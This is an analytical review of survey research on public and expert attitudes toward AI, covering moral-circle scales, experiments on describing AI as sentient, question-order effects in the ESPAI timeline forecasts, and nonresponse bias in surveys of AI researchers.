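"AI" also covers more varied things than "dolphin" does. In the 2021 wave of AIMS, Pauketat and colleagues found average concern of 3.33 for exact digital copies of human brains and 2.46 for AI characters in video games, a gap of 0.87 points. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared two differently recruited samples from 2024 and found a gap half that size, 0.43 points, in average concern for AI. An extended MES should therefore name several kinds of AI and report where respondents place each one.

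### Dividing a fixed stock of concern

MES respondents can put everyone in the inner circle, because the scale doesn't limit their total concern. In *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle*, Waytz, Iyer and colleagues (2019) instead gave 131 US adults a fixed 100 "moral units" to divide among 16 categories, from immediate family (1) through all mammals (10) to all things in existence (16). The categories didn't overlap, so units for extended family didn't also count for immediate family. Participants divided the units once to show how they divide their concern in daily life and once to show how people ideally should.

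Waytz's team scored the answers by multiplying each category's number by the units it received and adding up the results. A higher total means the person gave more units to distant beings.

The fixed stock and the MES can rank the same two people in opposite orders. Suppose Ana feels a strong duty to nearly everyone but spends most of her time and money on those closest to her. She gives 40 units to immediate family, 20 to extended family, 20 to her closest friends, 10 to other friends, 5 to people in her country and 5 to mammals. Ben feels little duty to anyone and splits his units equally, 6.25 to each category. Their scores are:

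Ana: 40×1 + 20×2 + 20×3 + 10×4 + 5×7 + 5×10 = 265

Ben: 6.25 × (1 + 2 + … + 16) = 850

On the MES, Ana puts every entity except the three villains in the inner circle and scores 27 × 3 = 81. Ben puts all 30 entities on the fringes and scores 30. Ana looks narrow when she divides a fixed stock and broad when she rates each entity independently. These results don't contradict each other, because she described her priorities in the first task and her obligations in the second.

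Waytz and colleagues recognised that the limit was artificial and gave another 263 people unlimited units. Conservatives still gave a larger share to humans than liberals did, but the correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.14, though with samples this small the fall could be chance. Ideology was unrelated to the total number of units people gave to humans or to nonhumans. That is weak evidence that liberals and conservatives care equally, because the totals ranged from 10 to 10⁵³ and a few enormous ones would largely determine the correlation. Leaving out the most extreme person didn't change the result, but taking logarithms of the totals would have been a better safeguard.

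### How people misread the heat maps

The best-known result from this research is a pair of diagrams, one for liberals and one for conservatives, each with 16 concentric rings. Bright patches show where people clicked. People on social media often share the diagrams as proof that liberals care more about animals, trees or even rocks than about their own families.

Waytz and colleagues asked participants to click on the ring that best represented the extent of their moral circle. Someone who clicks on "all mammals" is marking the outer edge of a circle that also includes their family. The bright patch on a heatmap of these clicks therefore shows how far participants' concern reaches, not where it is strongest.

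The published caption makes this mistake easy to make, because it describes the maps as "indicating highest moral allocation". But participants allocated the units in a separate task, in which more liberal participants came closer to an equal split between humans and nonhumans. The maps' colour scales also differ, with a maximum of 20 for liberals and 12 for conservatives, so the same colour doesn't represent the same number. Participants did both tasks, and some may have also treated the categories as non-overlapping when they clicked on the diagram. Waytz and colleagues found no effect of task order, which makes widespread confusion less likely.

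The diagram has a more basic flaw for AI. Its rings include alien lifeforms, plants and rocks, but only the outermost, "all things in existence", clearly covers machines. No ring fits a person who cares about robots but not about amoebae or rocks. Nested rings work only if everyone extends concern in the same order, and people probably don't do so for AI.

Other researchers have used the rings as a quick, single-question survey. *Predicting attitudinal and behavioral responses to COVID-19 pandemic using machine learning* describes this question as a measure of moral expansiveness, the name Crimston's team gave to the 30-entity total. The shared name makes it easy to treat the two measures as interchangeable, an error known as the jingle fallacy.

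### Direct questions about AI

AIMS avoids most of these difficulties because its questions are about AI itself. Respondents rate their concern for different kinds of AI and say how far they agree with statements about how people should treat sentient AIs. The percentages below come from the 1,232 US adults in the 2021 wave and leave out people with no opinion.

| Statement about sentient AIs (paraphrase) | Agreed |
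|---|---|
| People should protect them from anyone who would intentionally inflict pain on them | 82% |
| They deserve respect | 75% |
| People should protect them from physical damage without their consent | 68% |
| They deserve to be included in the moral circle | 48% |
| The welfare of AIs is one of the most important social issues today | 30% |

Agreement with the first and fourth statements differs by 34 points. If roughly the same people had opinions on both, at least a third of them would protect sentient AIs from cruelty without agreeing that these AIs belong in the moral circle. Some may have found "moral circle" an odd phrase. Others may oppose cruelty because of what it does to the person who inflicts it, as one might object to a child smashing a doll. Or they may set a much lower threshold for protection than for full moral standing. Pauketat and colleagues describe the same pattern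 in research more generally, with people routinely excluding AIs from the moral circle yet expressing some concern for their welfare.

Eighty percent of respondents also agreed that AIs should be subservient to humans, which a researcher who asked only about protection would miss. Most apparently saw no conflict between protecting AIs and keeping them subordinate, which is how many people think about farm animals.

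These results concern AIs that respondents have to imagine as sentient, and the word "sentient" itself raises agreement, so the results can't show how much people care about the AI systems they use. Older surveys varied even more. *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* reviewed five papers in which agreement that future artificial beings might deserve moral consideration ranged from 9.4% to 70%. The papers used different questions and different samples, including members of the World Transhumanist Association, so nobody can say how much of the range is due to wording.

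Pauketat and colleagues also found more concern for sentient AIs among vegans, people with more exposure to stories about AI, and people who tend to see technology as human-like or as having a spirit. People who thought less of beings because they are made of different material expressed less concern. Those who cared more about animals and the environment also tended to care more about sentient AIs. This fits the idea behind the MES that some people are more expansive in general, although some respondents' tendency to agree with statements regardless of content could also produce part of the pattern.

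### Choosing which AI it would be worse to harm

A conjoint experiment measures how much each of several features affects a choice. The researcher describes two options whose features vary at random, asks people to choose one, and repeats this many times. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024) used this method with 1,163 US residents. Each person saw 13 pairs of "artificial beings" and said which being in each pair it would be more morally wrong to harm. The descriptions covered seven of eleven possible features, mostly at one of three levels ("not at all", "somewhat" and "to a great extent").

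Because the levels are assigned at random, AIs that express emotions have, on average, the same other features as AIs that don't. The difference in how often people choose the two kinds is therefore the effect of emotion expression, averaged over the other features. Researchers call this the average marginal component effect.

| Change in the AI | Increase in the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
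| Acts on moral judgments to a great extent, compared with not at all | 24 points |
| Expresses emotions, same comparison | 22 points |
| Recognises emotions, same comparison | 18 points |
| Cooperates with humans, same comparison | 18 points |
| Human-like body, compared with no body | 16 points |
| Tries to avoid damage to a great extent, compared with not at all | 12 points |
| Uses human language, same comparison | 11 points |
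| Behaves autonomously, same comparison | 11 points |

Ladak and colleagues suggest that people find AI threatening and so reserve the most concern for AIs with good intentions. That may be right, but the experiment doesn't show that good intentions matter more than the ability to suffer, because suffering wasn't one of the features tested. The team deliberately described behaviour, such as expressing emotions, rather than saying that any AI felt something, because some people consider that impossible. The ranking also depends on the levels used for each feature. "To a great extent" may suggest a bigger change when it describes moral judgment than when it describes the complexity of a program.

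The results reveal nothing about how much people care overall. Participants had to choose one AI from every pair, so on average each AI had a 50% chance of being chosen. Since the three levels of moral judgment were equally common, and "somewhat" raised the chance by 11.3 points, the chance p for an AI with no moral judgment follows from

p + (0 + 0.113 + 0.237) / 3 = 0.5

p ≈ 0.38

An AI with a great deal of moral judgment was therefore chosen about 62% of the time. These figures could be the same whether people think harming either AI would be terrible or trivial. Ladak's team separately asked whether harming an artificial being could ever be wrong, and anyone who runs such an experiment should report the answers to that question alongside the effects.

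Answers to forced choices may also depend on what people mean by harm. Kicking a robot is easier to picture than harming a program, which could explain part of the effect of having a body. In a follow-up with 20 people, participants mostly gave reasons about the AIs themselves and understood harm broadly, as physical or psychological damage. This is reassuring, but the sample is too small to rule out a minority who thought only of violence.

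### Whether the tools measure the same thing

If the tools measured the same trait, they should correlate similarly with other traits. We can test this with political ideology, which Waytz's and Crimston's teams both measured. A negative correlation in the table means that more conservative people showed a narrower moral circle.

| Measure | People | Correlation with conservatism |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed stock, reach of the circle | 131 | −0.33 |
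| Unlimited stock, share given to nonhumans | 263 | −0.14 |
| Unlimited stock, total given to nonhumans | 263 | 0.04 |
| Full MES (2018 study) | About 260 | −0.25 on economic issues, −0.18 on social issues |
| Short MES (2018 study) | About 260 | −0.08 on economic issues, −0.11 on social issues |

Whether conservatives have smaller moral circles depends heavily on which tool is used. Crimston and colleagues think the short form has weaker links with politics than the full MES because it leaves out divisive entities such as refugees and national leaders. But the difference between the two forms could easily be due to chance on social issues, and is borderline on economic issues. Waytz's team didn't give the MES to the people who divided the units, so we have no direct correlation between those two tools.

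Concern also differs from belief in a mind. Across the 30 MES entities, people who saw more capacity for fear and pain had only somewhat higher totals, with a correlation of 0.30. In a study by Allen and Caviola, participants could earn more money by harming an AI that they didn't think was sentient. On average, they harmed it in about 1.8 of 3 rounds and gave up the extra money in the rest, which a questionnaire on AI sentience wouldn't have predicted. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI (2025)* cites this as evidence that people can show concern without believing in sentience.

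Respondents may also have held back less sympathetic answers to look kind. This seems a minor problem for the MES, because scores on its short form correlated at only 0.09 with a standard measure of the tendency to give socially desirable answers. But that measure detects people who claim to be flawless, for example by saying they always admit their mistakes. It may miss respondents who guess that researchers studying robot welfare hope for sympathetic answers.

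Scores are also hard to compare between countries. Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues, in *Moral Expansiveness Around the World*, studied 36 countries, but comparing their averages requires measurement invariance. Even the list of entities can vary. The Australian version of the MES replaces the Grand Canyon with Uluru and the US president with the prime minister. In four studies of Chinese participants, *People Who Identify with All of Humanity* found the familiar order, with family at the centre and murderers outside. The grouping of entities fitted well in two of the three follow-up studies and less well in the other, and the paper calls it "broadly replicable, rather than perfectly invariant". The order of concern therefore seems safer to compare across countries than the totals. However, this evidence covers only people, so it doesn't show where AI belongs in the order.

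### Choosing a tool

| Tool | What a high score means | Main weakness for research on AI |
|---|---|---|
| MES, full or short | Strong obligations to many kinds of beings | No AI on the list, and adding one barely affects the total |
| Fixed stock | A large share of limited concern goes to distant beings | Strong concern for family hides concern for others |
| Click on the rings | The circle reaches far out | AI appears only in the last ring, with everything else |
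| AIMS ratings and statements | Concern for a named kind of AI, or support for treating sentient AIs well | Many statements ask about imaginary AIs and involve no cost |
| Conjoint experiment | A feature makes harming one AI seem worse than harming another | Doesn't measure the level of concern |
| Paid choice | Willingness to give up money to spare an AI | People may be acting for the experimenter's benefit |

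A pollster who wants to know how many people care about AI should use the AIMS questions and ask separately about a familiar system, such as ChatGPT, and a future AI described as sentient. Researchers who want to know where AI ranks among animals and people can use the MES zones if they list several kinds of AI, report the placement of each, and soften the label on the outermost zone. The fixed-stock scale suits questions about budgets, such as whether people would divert charitable money from animals to AI, but it needs a separate category for AI.

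Designers who want to know which features make people treat a chatbot better should run a conjoint experiment and ask participants to rate how wrong it would be to harm each AI. Anyone who claims that the public would make real sacrifices for AI needs evidence from choices involving real money. A study of this kind should include a comparison object that nobody thinks can suffer, such as a calculator, to show how much of participants' restraint has nothing to do with AI.

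## Whether question order and introductory text change the answers

Even a well-written question about AI can get different answers depending on what respondents read just before it, such as an earlier question, a definition, or a description of the AI they are about to judge. Research on other subjects points to two main ways an earlier question affects a later one.

An earlier question can bring to mind something that people then use to answer a later one. In a study published in 1988, the psychologists Fritz Strack, Leonard Martin and Norbert Schwarz asked American students how happy they were with life in general and how often they went on dates. The two answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, with a correlation of −0.12. The correlation was 0.66 when the dating question came first, presumably because students still had their love lives in mind when they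 judged their lives as a whole. A 2005 meta-analysis by Ulrich Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi found that question order usually has a much weaker effect on ratings of life satisfaction.

An earlier question can also set a standard of comparison. In Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser's 1979 experiment, 61% of Americans said that a married woman who wanted no more children should be able to get a legal abortion. The figure was 48% among people who had first been asked about abortion when the baby has a serious defect. Not wanting another child may have seemed a weaker reason by comparison.

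In a survey on AI, the two mechanisms can have opposite effects. Someone who has just answered a question about deepfakes has harmful AI in mind and may rate extinction by AI as more likely. But they may also rate it as less likely, because extinction can seem far-fetched compared with deepfakes, which already exist. Researchers can't predict which effect will be larger, so they have to test for it. The dating experiment is also relevant to studies that correlate belief in AI minds with support for AI rights, because asking about one just before the other may create part of the correlation.

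### All tasks by 2047, all occupations by 2116

Question order may explain the largest unexplained gap in ESPAI, the survey of AI researchers. In all three published surveys, the predicted date for machines being able to do every occupation was far later than the date for every task (figures from Grace and colleagues). Yet an occupation seems to be a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

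| Forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance for every task | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 10% chance for every occupation | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance for every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance for every occupation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

In 2023 the gap between the occupation and task forecasts was 10 years at the 10% level and 69 years at the 50% level. But the ratio between them, counting from the date of the survey, was similar at both levels. Occupations took 3.5 times as long as tasks at the 10% level (14 years against 4) and 3.9 times as long at the 50% level (93 against 24). So respondents to the occupation question seem to have lengthened the whole timeline, including the near term.

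AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) confirms that different participants answered the two questions, 1,714 for tasks and 774 for occupations. Since the survey assigned questions at random, a difference between the two groups of people is an unlikely explanation. But the questions differed in three ways at once:

1. Only the task question told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption."
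2. Only the occupation question came after the series on single jobs, which ran from truck driver and surgeon to a job that respondents expected to be among the last to go.
3. One asked about tasks and the other about occupations, which respondents may not have understood as the same thing.

Every respondent got either all three features of the task question or all three features of the occupation question. The random assignment therefore shows that the features together affect the answers, but not which ones are responsible. Repeating the same survey reproduces the gap without separating their effects. Grace and colleagues write that they "do not know" the cause.

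A rough calculation suggests that the missing assumption isn't the main one. A straight line between the 2023 dates for tasks puts the chance of machines doing every task at about 30% by 2037, the year when the chance for occupations reached only 10%. Suppose respondents understood the two questions as the same apart from the assumption, and that a major disruption to science would prevent the milestone. If q is the chance of such a disruption by 2037, then

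0.30 × (1 − q) = 0.10

q ≈ 0.67

AI researchers would have to think there is a two-in-three chance that something severely disrupts science within 14 years. It's hard to believe they are that pessimistic, though some may have had a milder disruption in mind.

The questions about single jobs are a more plausible cause. Respondents who have just named one of the hardest jobs to automate still have it in mind when they are asked about all jobs. The most common answers were in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences, so many AI researchers were thinking of work much like their own. Changes between 2022 and 2023 fit this explanation. Among respondents who named years for given probabilities, the 50% date moved about 38 years closer for all occupations and 32 years closer for the job they had named, but only 12 years closer for all tasks. These averages leave out extreme answers, and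 the first two are imprecise.

That pattern doesn't prove an order effect, though. Full automation can't arrive before the last job is automated, so a careful respondent would connect the two dates even without the earlier questions. Those questions may have helped respondents think the problem through, in which case 2116 would be the more considered forecast, or they may have fixed respondents' attention on one difficult case.

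Meaning could matter too. Both definitions included instructions to ignore tasks for which being human is an intrinsic advantage, and to think about feasibility rather than adoption. But respondents probably find these instructions harder to follow when picturing a surgeon, with patients, colleagues and a licence, than when thinking about "every task". If so, the earlier questions and the word "occupation" strengthened each other's effects, and no analysis of the existing answers could separate those effects.

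An experiment could test how three features affect the answers: whether the question asks about tasks or occupations, whether it includes the assumption, and whether it follows the earlier series of questions. It would need eight versions of the question, one for each combination. The 2,488 people who answered in 2023 would have been enough for about 311 per version, and each feature could be tested by comparing two groups of about 1,244. Until someone does this, combining the two sets of answers into one range, as Adamczewski does, is more honest than quoting either date alone, but it doesn't explain why the two sets differ.

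Changes in question order could also explain part of the shift towards earlier dates between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, since AI Impacts lists "some changes to the order and flow of the questions" among the differences between them.

### Everyday risks before extinction

ESPAI could also provide a good test of whether question order affects answers to its risk questions. In 2023, half of the respondents rated how much concern eleven AI scenarios deserved, including misinformation, inequality and authoritarian control, before the survey mentioned extinction. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Katja Grace uses this split to answer critics who suspected that the survey focused so heavily on extinction that annoyed respondents quit.

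Neither the FAQ nor the main paper reports whether the two halves gave different estimates of the risk. The anonymised data are public, so someone could check. About 1,345 people saw the list, and a similar number answered the question on long-run outcomes without having seen it. Overall, 38% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, so the margin of error on a difference between the halves would be

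1.96 × √(0.38 × 0.62 × (1/1,345 + 1/1,359)) ≈ 0.037

or 3.7 points. That is precise enough to detect an effect half the size of the one that Schuman and Presser found. The list wasn't limited to everyday risks, however. One of its scenarios was a powerful AI with badly set goals causing a catastrophe, so the test would compare two introductions to extinction risk rather than one introduction with none.

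A different order effect may have made ESPAI's risk estimates look more robust than they are. Everyone answered the question on five long-run outcomes before getting one of the three direct questions about extinction or disempowerment. Grace and colleagues treat the similar results as a sign of consistency, but someone who has written 5% for one catastrophe may write 5% for the next to avoid contradicting herself. To test this, the team would have to ask some respondents a direct question first.

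### Describing an AI as able to feel

Experiments have tested the effect of introductory text much more thoroughly than that of question order. The clearest are by Pauketat and colleagues on Corion, the imaginary AI assistant. In the first experiment, 254 US adults read either that Corion was autonomous or that it wasn't. In the second, 256 others read either that it was sentient or that it wasn't. The table gives the differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation.

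| What respondents rated | Autonomous or not | Sentient or not |
|---|---|---|
| Corion's mind | 1.47 | 2.14 |
| Corion's other trait, which the text didn't describe | 1.30 (sentience) | 1.64 (autonomy) |
| How people should treat AIs in general | 0.44 | 0.24 (could be chance) |
| Whether fairness applies to AIs in general | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Whether AIs in general are harmful | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Support for bans on advanced AI | 0.12 (could be chance) | 0.30 |

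If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 2.14 means that the average person who read about a sentient Corion saw more mind in it than 98% of those who read about the other version. The difference was about 45 points on the 100-point scale. Much of this difference is reading comprehension, because people who are told that an assistant feels intense pleasure in a cool breeze will say that it has feelings without necessarily changing their minds about any real AI.

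The smaller numbers matter more for opinion surveys because they measure attitudes toward AI in general. One page about a single invented assistant raised agreement that AIs deserve good treatment by 0.3 to 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, or 6% to 10% of the scale's range. For comparison, between 2021 and 2023, ratings of AIs' capacity for emotion in AIMS rose by 2.5% of the range. A pollster who added a vivid paragraph to a yearly survey could easily mistake its effect for a change in public opinion.

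Two larger experiments, with 741 and 1,451 people, varied both traits together. The effects on perceived mind and moral concern appeared again. An autonomous Corion again made AIs seem slightly more harmful, but a sentient one no longer did. Describing Corion as sentient increased support for bans in the second experiment, decreased it in the third and had no effect in the fourth. Pauketat and colleagues pooled all four experiments and found an average d of 0.92 for sentience and 0.72 for autonomy. Those averages combine ratings of Corion's abilities, which the text changed most, with views on policy, which it changed very little, so they are not good estimates of how such text affects public opinion.

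The experiments had no group that read nothing about Corion's abilities, so the 45-point difference could arise because one text raised people's ratings, the other lowered them, or both. A control group can help separate these effects, as it did in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. Respondents imagined that they worked at a technology company and believed its largest AI model had come to have subjective experience. Some read that there were safeguards, some read that there were none, and the control group read neither. On a scale from −2 (oppose) to 2 (support), the public's average answer was 0.25 with safeguards, −0.70 without and 0.04 in the control group. Almost four-fifths of the gap came from the text that denied safeguards. Without the control group, a reader might have concluded that promising safeguards substantially increases support.

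Everyone in the Corion experiments also read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues stopped. This story can't explain the differences between groups, but it may have made every group more sympathetic. The average moral concern in these experiments is therefore a poor guide to the average among people who haven't read such a story.

### When people meet the AI themselves

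Introductory text has less influence, or at least less obvious influence, when people can judge an AI from experience. Banks and Li gave each of 46 people one of two introductions, chosen at random, before they chatted with Jackie, an AI companion. One described Jackie as a companion that reflects, thinks and has a "deep mind and emotion", and the other as a program that draws on a database and simulates social functions.

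After the first introduction, people rated Jackie's capacity for experience 0.11 points higher on a seven-point scale than they had earlier rated that of AI in general. After the second, they rated it 0.22 points lower, so the difference between the groups gives a d of 0.43. For agency, both groups' ratings rose, and d was 0.25. Either difference could be due to chance. With about 18 people per group in this analysis, the margin of error on d is roughly 0.65, so the results are compatible with anything from a slight effect in the opposite direction to a very large one in the observed direction. The study would have needed about 85 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.43. One of two measures of how good a companion Jackie might be was higher after the "mind" introduction, but the difference was only just larger than chance would readily produce. The other measure barely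 differed between the groups.

The evidence doesn't establish that conversation cancels the effect of an introduction. Jackie's two introductions were a few sentences long, while Corion's gave seven statements and an example, and Banks and Li found only tentative signs that people had taken in the difference. Asking people both before and after also creates an order problem, because the first questionnaire may influence answers to the second. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes one way to reduce this problem. Participants answered different but comparable questions before and after reading a briefing packet, so they couldn't repeat their earlier answers.

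### What definitions do

Definitions are also introductory text, and limited evidence suggests that small changes to them may not matter. The extra example about bias in ESPAI's definition of AI safety research changed answers by only d = 0.03, with a margin of error of about 0.11. In their fourth experiment, Pauketat and colleagues removed the labels "autonomy" and "sentience" from the descriptions of Corion, and most results stayed the same.

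Neither test is good evidence of how defining consciousness or sentience affects a survey's answers. The main definition of safety research stayed the same with or without the extra example, and the fourth Corion experiment still described sensations and moods at length. A more useful experiment would randomly assign people to read the AIMS definition of sentience, a broader definition that includes perception, or no definition, then ask all of them whether any existing AI is sentient. None of the surveys on AI consciousness discussed so far did this, so differences between their definitions may help explain why their results differ.

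### The few direct tests of order

Randomised tests of question order are rare in surveys on AI minds, moral concern for AI and AI risk. The nearest recent example, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked people about rules for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, in random order. Preferences shifted towards government regulation by 0.04 when a topic came second instead of first, and by 0.03 when it came third. They also shifted towards international rules by 0.03 when a topic came third. The importance people gave to safety didn't detectably change. The shifts are small but very unlikely to be due to chance, and they could come from fatigue or practice as well as the content of the earlier topic.

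The studies on AI minds and moral concern provide even less evidence. Task order slightly affected ratings of ChatGPT's consciousness but had no effect on answers to the moral-circle tasks of Waytz and colleagues, which weren't mainly about AI.

The effect of question order is unknown for most of the surveys, and these results don't justify treating it as harmless. Researchers could learn more from data they already have. For example, Pauketat and colleagues asked about Corion's mind, autonomy and sentience in random order. If their public data include the order each person saw, anyone can check whether people see more sentience in an AI after rating its autonomy.

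Randomising the question order gives only an average over several orders, which may differ from the result of asking a question on its own. When one result matters most, such as the share of people who think an existing AI is sentient, it is safer to ask that question first for a random half of the sample and later for the other half. In a survey of 1,232 people, the size of AIMS in 2021, this split would detect a shift of about 4.5 points in a share near 20%, without lengthening the questionnaire.

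## Whether nonresponse, dropout and convenience samples distort the results

In October 2023, AI Impacts emailed about 20,000 AI researchers an invitation to take ESPAI. About 1,600 of the emails bounced. Of the 18,459 researchers with working addresses, 2,778 answered at least one question, which AI Impacts counts as a response rate of 15%. Of those who started, 95% finished. AI Impacts couldn't find out what the other 85% think by rewording or reordering the questions, because they didn't answer any.

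### How wrong the survey could be

The most cautious way to handle missing answers is to assume nothing about them. In ESPAI, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. If r is the response rate and s is the share among respondents, the share among everyone invited must lie between two worst-case bounds:

lower bound = r × s = 0.15 × 58% ≈ 9%

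upper bound = r × s + (1 − r) ≈ 9% + 85% = 94%

The lower bound assumes that none of the researchers who didn't respond would give 5% or more, and the upper bound assumes that all of them would. A larger survey with the same response rate would have the same bounds. The bounds for the median are even wider, because when fewer than half of the people invited respond, the median of the whole group could be anything from 0% to 100%.

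Neither extreme is believable, so it helps to ask how strongly opinion would have to affect participation. If worried researchers are k times as likely to respond as the rest, then

true share = s / (s + k(1 − s))

| How likely worried researchers are to respond, compared with others | True share giving at least 5% | True share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds as likely | 67% | 48% |
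| Equally likely | 58% | 38% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 48% | 29% |
| 2 times as likely | 41% | 23% |
| 3 times as likely | 32% | 17% |

In this table, "worried" means giving at least the percentage at the top of the column, and k is how many times as likely worried researchers were to respond as other researchers. The true median drops below 5% once k exceeds 0.58 / 0.42, or about 1.4, so moderate self-selection would be enough to overturn the best-known ESPAI result. The finding that many researchers see at least a 10% risk is less sensitive to self-selection. If worried researchers were three times as likely to respond, about one in six researchers would still see a risk that high.

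Readers disagreed about the size of this effect when the results came out. In the comments on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader called lilly objected that unconcerned researchers may never have opened the survey, and that leading medical journals ask for response rates above 60%. Another commenter on the AI Impacts post replied that a threefold effect was implausibly large for a survey presented as being about progress in AI. They thought 1.5 was more realistic because the largest differences in participation between demographic groups were about that size. But even an effect of 1.5 would put the median below 5%, so this reply supports the survey's general picture more than its headline number.

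A high response rate doesn't guarantee a small bias. If 60% of people respond and their answers differ from those non-respondents would have given by 20 points, the survey is off by 8 points. If 15% respond and the difference is 5 points, it is off by about 4.

### Evidence about who answered

ESPAI's organisers tried to stop opinions about risk from influencing who took part. Their emails described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and offered $50. They also linked to earlier surveys and named some of the organisers, so a curious recipient could have found out more. In 2022 the team tried different logos and affiliations, including those of groups known for their concern about AI, and response rates before reminders stayed at 8–9% for each combination. As AI Impacts acknowledges, this wasn't a careful experiment. It also can't rule out that a logo attracted some worried researchers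 and put off as many unworried ones.

Some people left after seeing the first questions. According to Grace and colleagues, 492 of the 3,270 people who opened the 2023 survey answered nothing. They could have seen at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. If all 492 would have put the risk below 5%, including them would lower the share giving at least 5% from 58% to 49%. That assumption is extreme, and many probably left because they were busy.

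Too few people dropped out of the 2023 survey after their first answer to change its median estimate of extinction risk. Katja Grace considered a worst case in which the least worried 5% of respondents quit early and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the direct question about extinction. The median answer to that question would still be 5%.

The 2022 survey is weaker in this respect, because only 73% of respondents finished it. Of its 738 respondents, 559 answered the question on long-run outcomes, and 48% of those gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. If everyone who didn't answer would have given it a lower chance, the share among all respondents would have been 36%. In that extreme case, dropout in 2022 could explain the whole fall to 38% in 2023.

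Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average researcher. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation. She told Scientific American that she generally doesn't answer strangers who email her asking for more work, and guessed that the survey would attract junior people with emptier inboxes.

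Nonresponse by senior researchers doesn't seem to have changed the result much. Of respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. Academics and industry researchers had the same median. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave a higher median on the direct extinction questions, 10% rather than 5%. Researchers from Asia were also slightly less likely to respond, so correcting for that would raise the estimate. However, more experienced respondents were less pessimistic, with only 48% of those with at least 20 years in their current field giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

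These comparisons are reassuring about the respondents' demographics, but they can't show whether the respondents' opinions are representative. If academics and industry researchers hold the same views, a shortage of industry researchers doesn't distort the results. But in that case, having the right proportion of each also wouldn't show that worried and unworried researchers were equally likely to respond.

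Better evidence comes from how much respondents had thought about the subject. Only 10.3% said they had given a great deal of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the answer one would expect from people who work on AI safety. Suppose that all of them gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Without them, the share would be

(57.8 − 10.3) / (100 − 10.3) ≈ 53%

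The median among respondents who had given the subject little thought was 5%, which also indicates that the result didn't come from AI safety enthusiasts answering the survey in disproportionate numbers.

The survey still misses researchers who decline because they think the topic is foolish or harmful, as Thomas Dietterich did. In 2024 the organisers included a link for people to explain why they were declining. Twelve people used it, and two mentioned consequences they wanted to prevent, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from present problems. If a tenth of non-respondents refuse for such reasons and would all answer below 5%, while the others resemble the respondents, the true share answering 5% or more is 0.915 × 58%, or 53%. If two in twelve refuse for such reasons, the share is 50%. But with a sample of only twelve, the proportion of non-respondents with such reasons could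 plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 48%, and people who bother to explain a refusal are not typical of non-respondents.

All this makes the lower bound of 9% very unlikely. The claim that about half of AI researchers would give at least a 5% chance is easier to defend than the exact figure of 58%.

The team could narrow the range further by comparing people who answered at once with those who answered after reminders, which roughly doubled the response rate in 2022. If late respondents are less worried than early ones, people who never respond are probably less worried still. A larger reward may not increase participation. The $50 reward clearly raised it in a 2023 pilot, but Grace told lilly that a $100 offer the year before had, if anything, lowered it.

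### Other surveys of AI researchers

Low participation is normal in this field, and the reported rates depend on what researchers count. For the same 2019 survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives a response rate of 17%, while *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives 20%. Both count 524 responses, but the first divides them by the 3,030 people contacted and the second by a smaller number, apparently 2,652. Of the 524 respondents, 214 didn't answer the forecasting questions. Respondents were also less cited than non-respondents and more likely to be academics.

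For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), the survey team randomly picked attendees at three conferences in 2018, asked them in person to take part, and emailed a link to those who agreed. Half of the people who gave an email address responded. That rate is high, but it excludes everyone who declined in person.

The largest of these surveys, run by a team at University College London, was first published as UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025). Critics and defenders of ESPAI both cite it. Katja Grace puts its response rate at 4%, but *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports 7.6%. Both figures are correct, because they count different groups. The team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online, and 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey. Of these, 5,318 finished it, and the team kept only the 4,260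 who had also clicked "yes" on the consent form, or 4.3% of those invited.

| Survey | Response rate | What happened after people started |
|---|---|---|
| *Forecasting Transformative AI*, 2018 | 50% of those who gave an address | 81% finished |
| *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2019 | 17% or 20% | 59% answered the forecasting questions |
| ESPAI, 2022 | 17% | 73% finished |
| ESPAI, 2023 | 15% | 95% finished |
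| *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2024 | 6% | 86% finished |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 7.6% | 70% finished, 56% analysed |

Of everyone emailed, 16% opened ESPAI in 2023 and 13% finished it, about twice the rates for the London survey, which 7.6% started and 5.3% finished. O'Donovan and colleagues offered no payment for the London survey, and they accept that some self-selection is likely. But payment doesn't fully explain the difference. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* invited authors from the same venues as ESPAI seven months later, with the same $50 offer and an equally vague invitation, and had a response rate of 6.2%.

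Only 3% of the London respondents named existential risk as the one thing that most worried them about AI. This doesn't contradict ESPAI, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry most about misinformation, which 9% named. The two surveys asked different questions, so neither can be used to check the other for nonresponse bias.

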